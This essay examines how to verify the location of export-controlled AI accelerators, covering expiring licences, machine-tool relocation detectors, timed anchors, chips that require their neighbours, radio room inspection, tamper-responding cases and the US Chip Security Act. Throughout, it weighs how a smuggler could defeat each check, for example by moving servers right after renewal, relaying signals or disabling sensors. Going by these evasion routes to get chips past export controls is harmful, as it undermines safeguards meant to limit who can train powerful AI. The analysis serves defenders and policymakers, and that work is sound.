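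How long a smuggled server stays usable depends on which kind of meter its licence uses. Suppose the Singapore server has a 90-day licence and leaves for Shenzhen on day 1, arriving by sea two weeks later. With a clock, it has 75 days left on arrival and stops on day 90, even if it has sat idle. With a work meter, it arrives with 89 days of full-speed running left, all of which the holder can still use after storing the server in a warehouse for two years.

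### How long the gap lasts

If someone moves a server with a clock licence of length L on day m, the server can run in the wrong country for up to

L − m

days, less the time it spends in transit. A careful smuggler moves it straight after a renewal, so the worst case is the one to plan for. The table ignores transit time and assumes a working life of five years.

| Licence length | Longest run after a move on day 1 | Share of working life | Renewals per day for a million chips |
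|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 6 days | 0.3% | 143,000 |
| 30 days | 29 days | 1.6% | 33,000 |
| 90 days | 89 days | 4.9% | 11,000 |
| 1 year | 364 days | 20% | 2,700 |

For someone who smuggles servers to resell them, 89 days is probably too short to be worth the trouble. At a rental price of $2 an hour for each accelerator, a server with eight would earn about $34,000 in that time, a small part of what the server costs. A seven-day licence would expire before a server shipped by sea arrived.

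A 90-day licence would leave time for a serious training run by a buyer who could move about 2,000 servers at once and get them working quickly. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. If the 2,107 servers in the August 2025 audit had each held eight H100s, they could have done about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations in 89 days, or perhaps 5 × 10²⁵ at a realistic 40% of peak. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Spreading the renewal dates across the fleet would leave servers moved together with 45 days on average, and licences of a week or a month would leave less time still.

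Each licence renewal needs a new location check, because a request from a Singapore address doesn't show that the server is in Singapore. A server in Shenzhen can request its next licence through a computer in Singapore, and since the licence is only a file, it works just as well if it arrives an hour late. If the checks happened on known dates four times a year, a holder could fly the server back to Singapore for each one. Timed exchanges at unpredictable moments would make that impractical.

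With an expiring licence, the issuer can respond to a chip that doesn't answer a landmark without working out why. It declines to renew the licence, and the chip stops when its allowance runs out. This applies even to chips held by an openly adversarial state, though a state laboratory would then have a supply of expired chips to practise on. O'Gara and colleagues say attackers could target the meter, the stopping mechanism or the moments when the power is off. A flaw in the firmware would be the most damaging, because it would unlock every chip of that type.

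### What renewal costs honest owners

A company with 16,000 accelerators on 90-day licences would need 64,000 renewals a year. If one in 10,000 failed, six or seven chips would stop each year. A large training job depends on all its chips at once, so a single stopped chip can halt the whole job until somebody replaces it. Owners would therefore want to renew early, say on day 60, to leave 30 days to fix any problem. The new licence should then replace the old allowance instead of adding to it. Otherwise a chip would have 120 days left after each renewal, and one smuggled the next day could run for another 119.

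A chip also does not have to stop completely when its licence expires. O'Gara and colleagues note that it could keep working at a reduced level, or lose only one capability, such as fast memory transfers. An owner whose licence lapsed because of a lost email could then continue with small jobs, but so could a smuggler.

Offline licences are easy to deliver to air-gapped sites, which have no internet connection. Each file takes up a few hundred bytes, so a technician could carry licences for 16,000 chips on a small memory stick. But these sites can't take part in timed exchanges with distant landmarks, so somebody has to visit to check the chips' location before each renewal. With 90-day licences, that means four visits a year to each site. Annual licences require only one, but leave up to 364 days between checks. A device that detected when the server moved could justify the longer licence.

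Owners also have to trust the issuer, who can shut down their machines by not renewing their licences. O'Gara and colleagues warn that giving regulators too much power to restrict chips could hold back legitimate business and personal freedoms. An office in Washington, or the chip's maker, would decide every 90 days whether the Singapore company's data centre kept running. A trade dispute could affect that decision as easily as evidence of smuggling. The company's competitors would offer customers chips that didn't need licence renewals.

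O'Gara and colleagues suggest systems in which several parties issue licences together. A chip might accept a licence only if two of three bodies had signed it, for example the United States, Singapore and the maker. This would also protect against theft, because one stolen key would not be enough to sign a licence. With a single issuer, anyone who obtained its private key could sign licences for every chip that trusts it, and the maker couldn't replace the matching public key in chips already sold because it sits in unalterable memory.

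A longer licence also limits the issuer's power, since a company that is refused a renewal can keep using its chips until the old licence runs out. If a 90-day clock licence came up for renewal on day 60, the company would have 30 days to appeal. Shortening the licence to a week would leave a smuggler almost no time to use the chips, but an honest company would have only a few days to get a wrong decision reversed.

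## Machine tools that lock when they are moved

If a server could detect that someone had moved it, annual licences would be much less risky, because its chips could stop working on the day of the move instead of running for up to 364 more days. Makers of precision machine tools have sold this kind of protection for over 20 years. These tools cut metal parts under computer control. The most accurate ones can make parts for nuclear weapons, so Japan and the United States restrict their export.

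A relocation detector locks a machine tool after a move until the maker supplies a password. It needs no network connection, and it requires contact with the maker only after a move. Vernyi's *Machine Tools as WMDs* reports that Marubeni Citizen-Cincom fitted detectors to machines for Asian countries in 2001 and to all its new machines from April 2007. Yamazaki Mazak, a larger Japanese maker, followed that December, according to American Machinist's *Yamazaki initiative supports social responsibility and export compliance* (2007). Mazak's US president admitted that some customers might not want machines with detectors.

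### What the detector senses

A machine tool shakes whenever it cuts metal, so the detector has to distinguish a move from ordinary vibration. DMG MORI's *Relocation detection method and relocation detection unit* (2012), a patent application, does this by adding up accelerometer readings. Vibration mostly cancels out because it goes back and forth, while a lorry pulling away pushes the total in one direction. The device also adds or subtracts a fixed amount at set times, presumably to stop small errors from building up. If the corrected total passes a limit, the device registers a move.

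If a correction like this subtracts 0.01 metres per second from the total every second, it also hides any acceleration below 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity. That hardly matters for a machine tool, because no crane or lorry carries several tonnes that smoothly.

Other designs use a gyroscope to track the machine's rotation about the vertical axis, because a large machine is hard to get out of a factory and onto a lorry without turning it. The detector registers a move when the difference between the largest and smallest angles exceeds a limit. An earthquake shakes the machine but hardly turns it, so it is unlikely to trigger the detector.

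Both designs avoid most of the difficulty of dead reckoning because they only have to detect that a journey has begun. This takes seconds or minutes, so cheap sensors are good enough.

### Working without mains power

People usually unplug a machine before moving it, so one gyroscope design switches its detector on when mains power is lost. The detector runs on a rechargeable battery, and when it registers a move, it stores the result in permanent memory and switches itself off. The next time someone turns on the machine, the control system reads the stored result and prevents the machine from running automatically. The battery therefore has to last only until the detector registers the move, and the record remains even if the machine then sits in a warehouse for years.

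The obvious attack on a relocation detector is to remove its battery before moving the machine. MPM, Inc.'s *OSP300 Relocation Detection Unit Battery* (2025), a maintenance procedure for a control system made by the Japanese company Okuma, shows how one detector handles this. The battery holder has two connectors, so a technician can change the batteries with one connector still attached. If both are disconnected while the main breaker is off, the machine locks as though someone had moved it, and the owner needs a password to unlock it. The machine would presumably also lock if an honest owner let the batteries run down during a long shutdown.

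*Relocation detector for detecting relocation of apparatus* (Sakai and Yoshida, 2016) proposes a detector that generates electricity from the vibration of the move. It therefore needs no battery, but a gentle enough move would produce too little power for the detector to register it.

### Who unlocks it

DMG MORI, a Japanese-German maker, fits GPS-based relocation detectors to all its machines and sends its own staff to unlock them. According to DMG MORI's *Export Control*, authorised employees register the satellite coordinates of the intended site and the name of the colleague who will visit. The machine stays locked unless that colleague takes a new reading beside it and confirms that the coordinates match. A hidden transmitter could fool the colleague's receiver, but the colleague would still know which country they were in.

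The US maker Haas lets customers do this themselves with a phone app. The customer photographs the front of the building, the machine and its serial-number plate, and Haas typically takes one business day to review the submission before releasing a code. This is cheaper than a visit but easier to cheat, because the holder controls the phone and can move the plate to another machine. Customers can also use the procedure to get a code that disables the motion sensor for five days. This is useful for planned work, but it also gives the holder enough time to fly the machine to another continent.

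In both procedures, the maker unlocks the machine based on coordinates or photographs that somebody collects on site. The detector senses only motion and can't supply that information, so the machine locks whether it goes to the next building or to Russia. If the maker is deceived into unlocking it in the wrong country, it will run there until somebody moves it again. In a comment on Techdirt's *Latest Twist On DRM Of Physical Products*, an article about owners locked out of their own machines, a reader suggested checking whether the current location is within a set radius of home. That comparison takes only a line of code, but the machine would still need a current location that its owner can't fake.

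### Detectors in Japan's export rules

Japan's trade ministry, METI, relaxes a consent requirement for exporters that fit detectors. The foreign buyer of a controlled machine tool normally has to promise to get the exporter's consent before moving it. Under METI's *輸出貿易管理令別表第１の２の項（１２）に掲げる貨物の輸出許可等に係る事前同意について* (2010), a notice on prior consent, the promise can leave out moves within the same country if the machine has a detector and its owner and user stay the same.

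The conditions fall mainly on the maker. It must guarantee that the detector will register any move off the original floor, even to another floor of the same building, and disable the machine. It must also keep the password to itself and get the exporter's consent before releasing it. The exporter must check that the buyer is keeping its promises about how it uses the machine. The exporter's consent is still required, but only when the owner asks for the password, and the lock makes this requirement much harder to ignore than a written promise.

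In March 2014, METI made detectors compulsory for stock sales to a group of destinations that included China, India and Singapore. In a stock sale, a maker ships a machine to a foreign dealer before there is a final buyer. CISTEC's *東南アジア向けストック販売に関する規制強化の見直しについて* (2015), a letter from a Japanese trade-control body, asked METI to exempt Singapore, Taiwan and five other places in the region. CISTEC accepted the rule for China and India, where the rule had made stock sales possible. But its members complained that a detector would make small lathes uncompetitive on price, and that firms without local service networks would have to send staff from Japan to enter passwords. According to the letter, METI introduced the rule because buyers kept breaking their promises.

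In *移設検知装置のインセンティブに関する要望* (2021), the Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association and CISTEC acknowledged that machine tools accounted for nearly all such breaches. They asked METI not to count a move as a breach if the detector had locked the machine, arguing that a machine that can't cut metal can't make weapons. As proof, the exporter would submit photographs of the machine, its locked control panel and its serial number. The argument is sound as long as the machine stays locked, but the photographs show only that it was locked when they were taken.

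### Machines that reached Russia and China

The Kyiv Independent's *Japan finds Russian military got banned machine tools through Chinese companies* reports on a 2025 investigation by METI, Japan's trade ministry. More than 300 precision machines made by the Japanese company Tsugami had gone missing after being sold to seven Chinese companies. Ukraine's sanctions commissioner said about 30 of them had turned up in Russia. Japan ordered Tsugami to end its contracts with the intermediaries and stop supporting its machines in Russia, since nobody could disable them remotely.

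The trade appears to be much larger than those 30 machines. StateWatch, a Ukrainian group, puts Russia's 2024 imports of Tsugami lathes and parts at more than $62 million. According to The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, one company already under sanctions bought 87% of the Tsugami machines that Russia imported that year.

It is unclear whether the missing machines had detectors. Many may not have, because Tsugami is known for small lathes, the type for which CISTEC's members said the cost was too high. If the machines did have detectors, someone must have obtained the passwords or disabled the detectors. The difference matters for AI chips because a law could close a gap in coverage, whereas a bypassed detector would mean that the lock itself had failed.

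Other evidence has the same gap. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ukrainian Govt exposes foreign technology fuelling Russia's war* reports that Ukrainian military intelligence had listed 1,404 foreign machine tools from 378 manufacturers in Russian weapons production by 17 November 2025. Nikkei's *Western machine tools evade sanctions to fuel China's nuclear program* used more than 900 bidding and contract documents to show that China's main nuclear weapons laboratory had obtained many Western machines despite export controls. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Exposes German, Japanese, and Other Tech Still Powering Russia's War Machine* reports that Ukrainian military intelligence has called for mandatory tracking systems that would stop equipment from running without authorisation, which suggests that the agency considers the present, largely voluntary use of detectors inadequate.

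Lists of machines in use at weapons plants can't show how often detectors succeed, because they leave out machines that locked and stayed locked. The 2021 request to METI is better evidence that detectors trip in practice, since the industry would have had little reason to ask for special treatment of locked machines if there were none. But the request contains no numbers, and there seem to be no published figures on how many illegally moved machines have locked or how many owners have bypassed the lock.

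### When to arm a detector on a server

Relocation detectors suit machine tools because the machines weigh tonnes, stay bolted to the floor and need visits from their maker's engineers. An H100 on a plug-in card weighs less than 2 kg, fits in a suitcase and can run for years without a visit from Nvidia. It also makes several legitimate journeys before it is used, from the chip factory to the board maker, then to the server assembler, the distributor and the data centre.

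A detector armed before shipping would trip on the first of these journeys. The simplest solution is to ship the server locked, as though its detector had already tripped, and arm the detector after the check at installation. The detector would then preserve the result of that check.

Later moves are harder to handle. Technicians slide servers out on rails to change a fan, and they replace accelerators that fail. A gyroscope would help distinguish a server on rails, which moves forwards and back without turning, from one leaving the building, which has to go round corners. A failed accelerator has to go back to the maker, and its replacement needs a new check. At the replacement rate of 0.45% a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite, a site with 16,000 accelerators would need about 72 checks a year.

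### Powering it

Powering the motion sensors is a small problem. A low-power accelerometer and a sleeping microcontroller together draw about 3 microamps, so a 225 milliamp-hour coin cell could run them for about eight years. A gyroscope needs far more power, but it could stay off until the accelerometer detects movement.

However, a detector that works only when the mains is off would be useless in a server. Most servers have at least two power supplies, so a holder could plug one into a portable battery, unplug the other and wheel the server away while it was running. Police forensic teams use a similar method to remove a suspect's computer without shutting it down. The detector would have to run all the time and ignore the vibration of the server's own fans.

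A small, light device is also easier to move smoothly. A holder could carry a single accelerator on springs and a motorised gimbal, like a film camera, which nobody could do with a machine tool. But it would probably be easier to open the server's case in Singapore, disconnect the sensor or feed it false readings, and then ship the server. The same attack is possible on machine tools, but a smuggler may have to work out a new method for each maker's control system. Thousands of AI servers can be identical, so one method would work on all of them. A sealed enclosure that disabled the chips when opened would therefore matter more than the quality of the sensor.

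### False alarms

A plaque reproduced in the Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association's *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024) warns that excessive vibration, as well as a move, will stop the machine. For a factory with one locked lathe, waiting a day for a code is a nuisance. A data centre with 2,000 servers and a false alarm rate of 1% a year could manage the resulting 20 alarms. An earthquake that tripped every detector at once would be far worse, since stopping 16,000 accelerators for a day would cost $768,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour each.

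AI servers have an advantage here because most can reach a network. After an alarm, a landmark could time a signed reply from each chip, and the issuer could send a new licence within minutes, without a visit. The firmware could also shorten the current licence to a few days instead of stopping work immediately. Inventors have proposed a similar grace period for machine tools. Air-gapped sites would still have to wait for someone to visit.

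### Chip, board or rack

A detector inside the accelerator itself would be the hardest to disconnect. But motion sensors need different manufacturing processes from processors, and the package would have to hold a battery next to a chip that gives off hundreds of watts of heat. A detector would be easy to add to the circuit board, and even at $1,000 it would cost well under 1% of the price of an eight-accelerator server, so the price objection from the makers of small lathes doesn't apply. Its weakness is that the holder can reach the wire between the sensor and the accelerator.

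The rack is the closest match to a machine tool. Nvidia's NVL72, which holds 72 accelerators, weighs about 1.4 tonnes and depends on liquid-cooling pipes. An owner would rarely want to move it, so a detector bolted to the frame would raise few false alarms. But the holder could take out the accelerators and leave the rack and its detector in place. The detector would protect the accelerators only if they could not work outside that rack.

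## Tying chips to a building or to one another

Chips can be bound to a particular trusted object, for example so that accelerators can't work outside their rack. A bound chip regularly checks that the object is still nearby and stops if it gets no valid answer. The object could be a device fixed in the building, the other chips in the cluster, or the room or case around the chips.

Somebody outside still has to establish where the object is, but that is easier for one object than for thousands of chips.

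### An anchor in the building

An anchor is a trusted device that has its own secret key and is fixed in a data centre by the verifier. The chip sends it a random number and times the reply. By the formula used for landmarks, a round trip of 1 microsecond means the anchor is within 100 m if the signal travels through optical fibre, or 150 m if it travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. If the holder moved the chip to Shenzhen and relayed the messages to an anchor left in Singapore, the round trip would take at least 17.3 milliseconds, about 17,000 times as long.

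With a margin that large, the chip can safely do its own timing. Slowing its clock by a quarter could defeat a landmark test, but someone holding the chip in Shenzhen would have to slow the clock 17,000-fold to pass the anchor test. If the same clock drove the processors, the chip would then do almost no work.

A microsecond is too short for an ordinary digital signature, which typically takes tens of microseconds or more. Cryptographers get around this with a technique called distance bounding, which moves the slow work out of the timed exchange:

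1. The chip and the anchor share a secret key. They exchange fresh random numbers and combine them with the key to calculate the same two lists of 128 bits.
2. The chip sends a single random bit. The anchor immediately returns the next bit from the first list if it received a 0, or from the second if it received a 1.
3. They repeat step 2 for all 128 positions, and the chip times each reply.

A holder in Shenzhen would need a device beside the chip that answered before the real anchor could. The device could query the anchor in advance with a guessed bit. That guess would be right half the time. When it was wrong, the device would have to guess the answer, which would also work half the time, so it would succeed in three-quarters of rounds on average. Its chance of passing all 128 rounds is (3/4)¹²⁸, or about 1 in 10¹⁶.

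Each network switch on the way can add up to about a microsecond, so a 100 m limit would probably need a dedicated cable or a short-range radio link. A rule that only requires the chip to be in a particular country can be much looser. A round-trip limit of 100 microseconds allows at most 15 km, which still rules out Shenzhen if the anchor is in Singapore, and Kaliningrad if it is in Gdansk.

The holder could still ship the anchor to Shenzhen along with the chips, so the verifier needs a way to detect that it has moved, such as a relocation detector or landmarks that time its replies. Either is easier to set up for one anchor than for every chip. Nobody has a legitimate reason to move the anchor, so its detector would raise fewer false alarms than one in a server that technicians regularly slide out. The anchor can also carry equipment that would be too expensive to put in every accelerator.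 A $3,000 atomic clock costs about 19 cents per chip if 16,000 chips share the anchor.

If all the chips in a building share one anchor, they all stop when it breaks, and they can all be fooled if its key leaks. A data centre would want spare anchors, but if each chip needed only one of three, the holder could take one to Shenzhen and run both sites. Requiring two of the three would let only one site work at a time.

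### Servers that won't start without their network

Companies already use a simpler form of anchor to protect data on stolen servers. Red Hat's software manual *Chapter 17. Network-Bound Disk Encryption (NBDE)* describes a server with encrypted disks. The server can't rebuild the disk key alone, so when it starts, it contacts a key server, called a Tang server, and combines the reply with data stored on its own disk. If it can't reach enough Tang servers, it keeps trying and doesn't start until it can.

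The manual compares network-bound encryption with keeping the disk key in a TPM, the security chip that NIST used for its location labels. A TPM protects the data if a thief takes only the disk. If the thief takes the whole server, the TPM goes with it, and the server decrypts its disks wherever someone plugs it in. With network-bound encryption, decrypting the disks requires something that stays behind when the server is stolen.

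Red Hat's *Chapter 9. Configuring automated unlocking of encrypted volumes by using policy-based decryption* describes Tang as a server for "binding data to network presence", which is different from physical location. Red Hat's documentation calls the geographic location of Tang servers relatively unimportant. The exchange does not measure distance, so a private network link from Shenzhen to Singapore would satisfy the check. Red Hat relies on firewalls to prevent this, and warns against giving a technician at a cut-off site remote access to the Tang network.

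The check also happens only when the server starts. As an extreme way to recover from a network failure, the manual mentions running a server on battery power, starting it somewhere with a network connection, and bringing it back while it is still running. A smuggler could likewise start a server where the check passes and then move it elsewhere on battery power, so an accelerator would have to repeat its check while it worked.

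More importantly, an owner who uses Tang is defending against theft. That owner can copy the Tang keys to a backup folder, or reveal a passphrase before a planned network outage so that someone on site can start the server by hand. Under a location rule, the owner may be the smuggler, so the anchor's key must be impossible to copy and there can be no passphrase.

Changing the anchors is also risky. To replace a Tang key, administrators create a new one, update every server that uses the old one, and then delete the old one. A server that loses power during the update may not start again. If all the original Tang servers are lost, administrators have to reinstall every server that relied on them. For accelerators, the equivalent would be another visit from whoever set up the binding. Network-bound disk encryption is a mature product, but nobody seems to have built a timed anchor for accelerators.

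### Proof of cloud

Some cloud customers want evidence that their programs run in a well-guarded building. Recent processors can run a program in encrypted memory and attest to which program is running, but not to where the processor is. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) explain in *Proof of Cloud* that location matters because someone with physical access to a processor could forge its attestations. Researchers have extracted the signing keys from Intel processors using attacks on the memory wiring that cost under $1,000. These attacks were on ordinary server processors, and would be harder on an H100, whose memory is in the same package as the chip.

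The design adds a signature from the machine's TPM, which the cloud provider has certified as part of its data centre. An attacker could otherwise run the program on a machine at home and borrow the TPM signature from an honest machine in the cloud. To prevent this, the program includes a fingerprint of the signing key in its attestation, and the key works only if the machine started with approved software. The verifier also checks that both sources report the same startup measurements.

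Rezabek and colleagues tested the design on Google Cloud and proved that it resists an attacker who controls all the software on the machine. They assume that the cloud provider won't tamper with the hardware, because the damage to its reputation would outweigh any gain. This assumption is reasonable for Google, but not for a shell company that bought servers to resell them.

Intel has a simpler scheme, in which the data centre's operator signs a statement that a particular processor belongs to its inventory. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, describe both designs as snapshots of one moment. A dishonest operator could remove a machine from the building, and it would keep producing valid proofs until the statement expired or the operator updated its inventory. An honest operator can move a machine easily, since only the inventory has to change.

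Public registries of processors are starting to appear. According to Flashbots, a blockchain research organisation, Google lets anyone look up whether a processor's identifier belongs to its cloud. zkVerify (2025), a member of an industry group called the Proof of Cloud Alliance, says that the group's registry links processors to verified facilities and that several members sign each entry. The signatures prevent one member from altering the record alone, but each entry is only as recent as the last check. These systems identify server processors, not accelerators, so a holder could remove the accelerators and leave the registered server in place.

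### Chips that need one another

The trusted object could instead be the rest of the cluster. Mark Tehranipoor, a professor at the University of Florida and co-founder of Caspia Technologies, told Semiconductor Engineering about a method in which systems keep pinging their neighbours. Anyone moving one system would have to move the whole neighbourhood. The method shows that the systems are together, he said, but not exactly where they are.

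Suppose a cluster has 1,000 chips, and each works only while 900 others reply within a short time limit. If thieves take 100 chips, each stolen chip can reach only 99 others in time, so it stops. But the 900 chips left behind stop too, because each can reach only 899 others. The original site can lose at most 99 chips and keep running.

A lower requirement would be easier on the honest site and also on the thief:

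| Others each chip must find | Smallest stolen group that works | Most chips that can be missing from the original site |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 901 | 99 |
| 700 | 701 | 299 |
| 500 | 501 | 499 |
| 250 | 251 | 749 |

If each chip needs 500 others to work, the holder cannot split the cluster into two working groups, because they would need 1,002 chips between them. If each needs only 250 others, the holder could split the cluster into three working groups and send two of them abroad.

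A holder can get past all of these rules by moving the whole cluster. That means shipping 125 servers weighing about 16 tonnes in total, which is a small load for a group that diverts servers by the thousand. The servers can also go in batches. The chips would stop when the first batches left and start again once 901 of them were running in Shenzhen. The firmware could prevent this by staying locked after any long separation until somebody outside approved a restart, but an honest site would then also need approval after a long power cut.

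The time limit on replies matters here as it does with an anchor, because without it the holder could leave 900 chips in Singapore and relay their replies to the 100 in Shenzhen. Each of those 100 already has 99 genuine neighbours, so under the time limit the holder would have to extract the keys of 801 more chips.

The chips could also use secret sharing. Red Hat offers this for its Tang servers, for example to require any three out of five servers. For the cluster, the maker would split one secret into 1,000 pieces, of which any 901 would be enough to rebuild it. This needs fewer signatures, but a holder who read the rebuilt secret from a single chip would no longer need the other 900.

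#### Who belongs to the group

Each chip needs a list of the others, and an outside issuer has to control that list. If chips formed a group automatically the first time they were switched on, servers that smugglers had sent straight to China would form a valid group there. The issuer should therefore sign the list only after a location check at installation.

Repairs change the list. The study that Avellar and Grunewald cite, with 0.45% of accelerators replaced a year, implies four or five replacements a year in a cluster of 1,000. Hardware has failed more often in other clusters. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports eight hardware failures in a year in a cluster of 128 second-hand Nvidia V100s, a rate of 6.25%, though that count covers more than the GPUs. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month at IBM, where many of the faults needed repair by the supplier. If IBM's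 rates applied to the accelerators in a cluster of 1,000 and nobody added the replacements to the list, a margin of 99 chips would run out in two to five months.

So the issuer would have to sign new lists, perhaps a few times a year at the low rate and every month at the high one. Letting the chips vote on new members would avoid outside contact, but a holder could then add chips that no inspector had seen, so the issuer's signature is safer.

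The number of chips missing at any moment is a smaller problem. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) studied a University of Illinois system with 1,168 GPUs over 855 days. Its GPU servers were available 99.5% of the time, so about five chips in 1,000 would be missing on average. Operators also remove some working servers because of poor performance or as a precaution, according to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), which followed 63 servers with 504 Nvidia B200s for 55 days. A margin of 99 chips covers 12 missing servers with eight accelerators each, which should be plenty for scattered faults.

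Faults that affect many servers at once are more serious. The Illinois system had eight system-wide outages, three caused by network problems and one by a tornado that disturbed the power supply. A network fault that cut off 13 servers would stop all 1,000 chips, including the 896 that still worked normally and could reach each other.

Tehranipoor's description suggests that mutual recognition is further along than timed anchors, but there seem to be no published tests of it on AI servers. Avellar and Grunewald's September 2026 list of checks that could be in place within about a year includes neither.

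### Checking a room by radio

A verifier can also check whether anything in a distant room has moved. Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues did this with radio waves in *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments* (*Nature Communications*, 2023). Their main purpose was to monitor stored nuclear warheads without frequent inspections, but they also name data centres as a possible use.

Radio waves bounce off the walls and everything else in a room before they reach a receiver, so the received signal depends on where every object is. The team put two antennas and some empty steel drums in a steel container 6 m long and about 2 m wide and high. They added 20 small aluminium mirrors, each with a motor that could turn it to 200 positions. Every combination of mirror positions produces a different signal, and the team recorded signals at 100 frequencies between 3 and 9 GHz.

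The verifier visits the room once to install the equipment and seal the door. During the visit, the verifier sets the mirrors to many random combinations, records the signal for each, and keeps the list secret. Afterwards, the verifier sends one of these combinations over the network, and the holder must set the mirrors to it and return the signal within a short time. The verifier compares the returned signal with the recorded one and never uses that combination again. To stop the holder from working between queries, the verifier also sends decoys that aren't on the list. One reading takes about 0.4 seconds, so recording enough combinations for one real query an hour for a year would take just under an hour.

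Over four weeks, repeated readings of the same combination stayed close together, and different combinations gave clearly different signals. Moving a drum by about 1 mm changed the signal by more than three standard deviations of its normal variation. Moving it by 7.5 mm changed the signal as much as removing it.

To defeat the method, a holder has to predict the right signal. Reading a secret out of a chip wouldn't help, because the method doesn't rely on a device key or a tamper-resistant sensor. Simulating the container's radio waves in full would involve about a trillion unknowns, roughly 1,000 times as many as in the largest simulations the team found, and the holder would have only seconds to do it.

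Machine learning is a better attack. The holder can operate the mirrors privately, collect examples and train a model to predict the signal. The best model the team tried was a neural network. After about a million examples, it could not fool the verifier when 16 or more mirrors were in use, but its errors shrank steadily with more examples. The team estimates that 11 million examples would be enough to defeat all 20 mirrors. Collecting them would take about eight weeks, which is short compared with the life of a data centre. The verifier could add mirrors. Thousands of spare accelerators wouldn't help the holder much, because the equipment takes its readings one at a time.

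A busy data centre is much harder to test than a sealed container. Technicians move around, cables shift, and someone has to replace failed parts. Each visit would change the room's signal, and the verifier would have to come back and record a new list. The approach might suit sealed server containers that stay closed for months, if the operator were willing to leave broken machines inside.

Tobisch and colleagues suggest preparing a container in advance and installing it wherever the holder chooses, which they call a "room within a room". If a holder could ship such a container to Shenzhen without shifting its contents by more than a millimetre or so, and keep answering the queries on the way, the signals would still match. This would be extremely difficult, but it shows that the method checks only how the objects are arranged. The verifier knows their address only from the set-up visit.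 The experiment is a proof of principle for storage, and nobody seems to have tried the method with running servers.

### Cases that respond to tampering

A sealed case around the electronics is easier to maintain than a sealed room. Payment terminals and the devices that protect banks' secret keys already use such cases. A mesh of fine wires surrounds the circuits, and a battery keeps the key in memory. If someone drills through the mesh, a sensor circuit erases the key. An accelerator that lost its key this way could no longer respond to a landmark or its neighbours, and its firmware could be written not to run without the key.

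An AI server is harder to enclose than a bank's security device, which uses little power and needs only a few cables. A server with eight accelerators can draw about 10 kilowatts, so its case needs openings for cooling air or liquid, as well as for fast network cables. A probe could enter through any of these openings.

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, would put an accelerator in a case of this kind. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* outlines a version that destroys the accelerator if it detects tampering. Its secure processor can save copies of the accelerator's memory for checking, and can control which other chips the accelerator exchanges data with. The second function would suit mutual recognition, because the processor could keep the list of approved neighbours and block all other chips. The holder couldn't bypass it without opening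 the case.

According to the paper, engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips, which is faster than the paper's estimate for FlexHEG in general. It also says the vast majority of the verification methods it covers need years of research first. The paper dates from November 2024. Avellar and Grunewald's list of near-term methods, from almost two years later, does not include tamper-responding enclosures.

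Fitting an enclosure to a chip already in use may not protect its key, which could have leaked before the chip was sealed. To avoid this, the installer would have to load a new key while fitting the enclosure, or the maker would have to seal each chip before selling it. Either way, the verifier has to trust the people who do the sealing and the factory that makes the enclosures.

An enclosed server can move to another room in the same building without trouble because the case goes with it, but repairs are a problem. A technician who opened the case to change a fan would set off the same response as a smuggler, unless the maker had authorised the repair in advance. False alarms would also be expensive if the response destroyed the hardware. In a fleet of 16,000 accelerators worth $30,000 each, an annual false alarm rate of 0.1% would cost $480,000 a year. Erasing the key would be a milder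 response, since the maker could load a new one after an inspection.

A well-funded state could buy a few hundred enclosed accelerators and destroy most of them while learning how to open one without being detected. For a shell company, that would probably cost more than the smuggling earned. But neither has to open the enclosure to move it, and an intact enclosure works the same way in Shenzhen as in Singapore. It can protect an anchor's key or a chip's clock from the holder, but a landmark or an inspector still has to establish where the enclosure is.

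## The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tracking software

The Chip Security Act, a US bill, relies on location checks by landmarks, inspectors and trusted operators. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI accelerators, offers its customers free software that estimates where their chips are. Neither the bill nor the software relies on a chip to determine its own location.

### The scale of smuggling

Nobody knows how many restricted chips reach China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites one estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips reached the country in 2024 and 2025, with about as much computing power as one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. At roughly $30,000 each, those chips would be worth $13.5 billion.

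Tavenner's article is an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). He says that indictments and investigative journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together set a minimum for the total amount smuggled. Researchers at Epoch AI and CNAS have built statistical models from those cases, but they have to guess how much smuggling goes undetected. The total is twice the known amount if half of it is hidden, but ten times the known amount if 90% is hidden.

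Marketplace's *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025) cites a Financial Times report that at least $1 billion of banned Nvidia chips were circulating on China's black market. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, trade data and company records to trace likely routes into China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Kondi also traced who owns a $4.6 billion chip importer that US authorities were already scrutinising.

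In 2025 Nvidia played down chip smuggling, arguing, according to Marketplace, that building big data centres with stolen chips was neither technically nor economically feasible. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators that smugglers are getting computers with the company's chips into China (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

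### How the bill has changed

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original gave the Commerce Department 180 days to start requiring "chip security mechanisms" on exported accelerators. A revised House draft from July 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), extended this to a year and gave examples of what would count:

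- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- periodic certifications by a US-headquartered company, or its subsidiary, that it can account for all its chips and has kept them under continuous, secure control
- pings from a trusted landmark, using secure software or firmware
- any other method that the Commerce Secretary finds can establish a chip's location "with significant confidence"

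All of these use outside information, though from very different people. The certification option relies on the operator's word, which is sensible for a large American cloud company because it has little reason to smuggle its own servers. The draft didn't offer this option to foreign-owned companies.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its own version in March 2026. The July 2025 draft called for mechanisms that "implement location verification". The committee's main requirement is instead "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted to destinations of concern" (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). This is easier to establish, because a verifier only has to rule out the forbidden countries.

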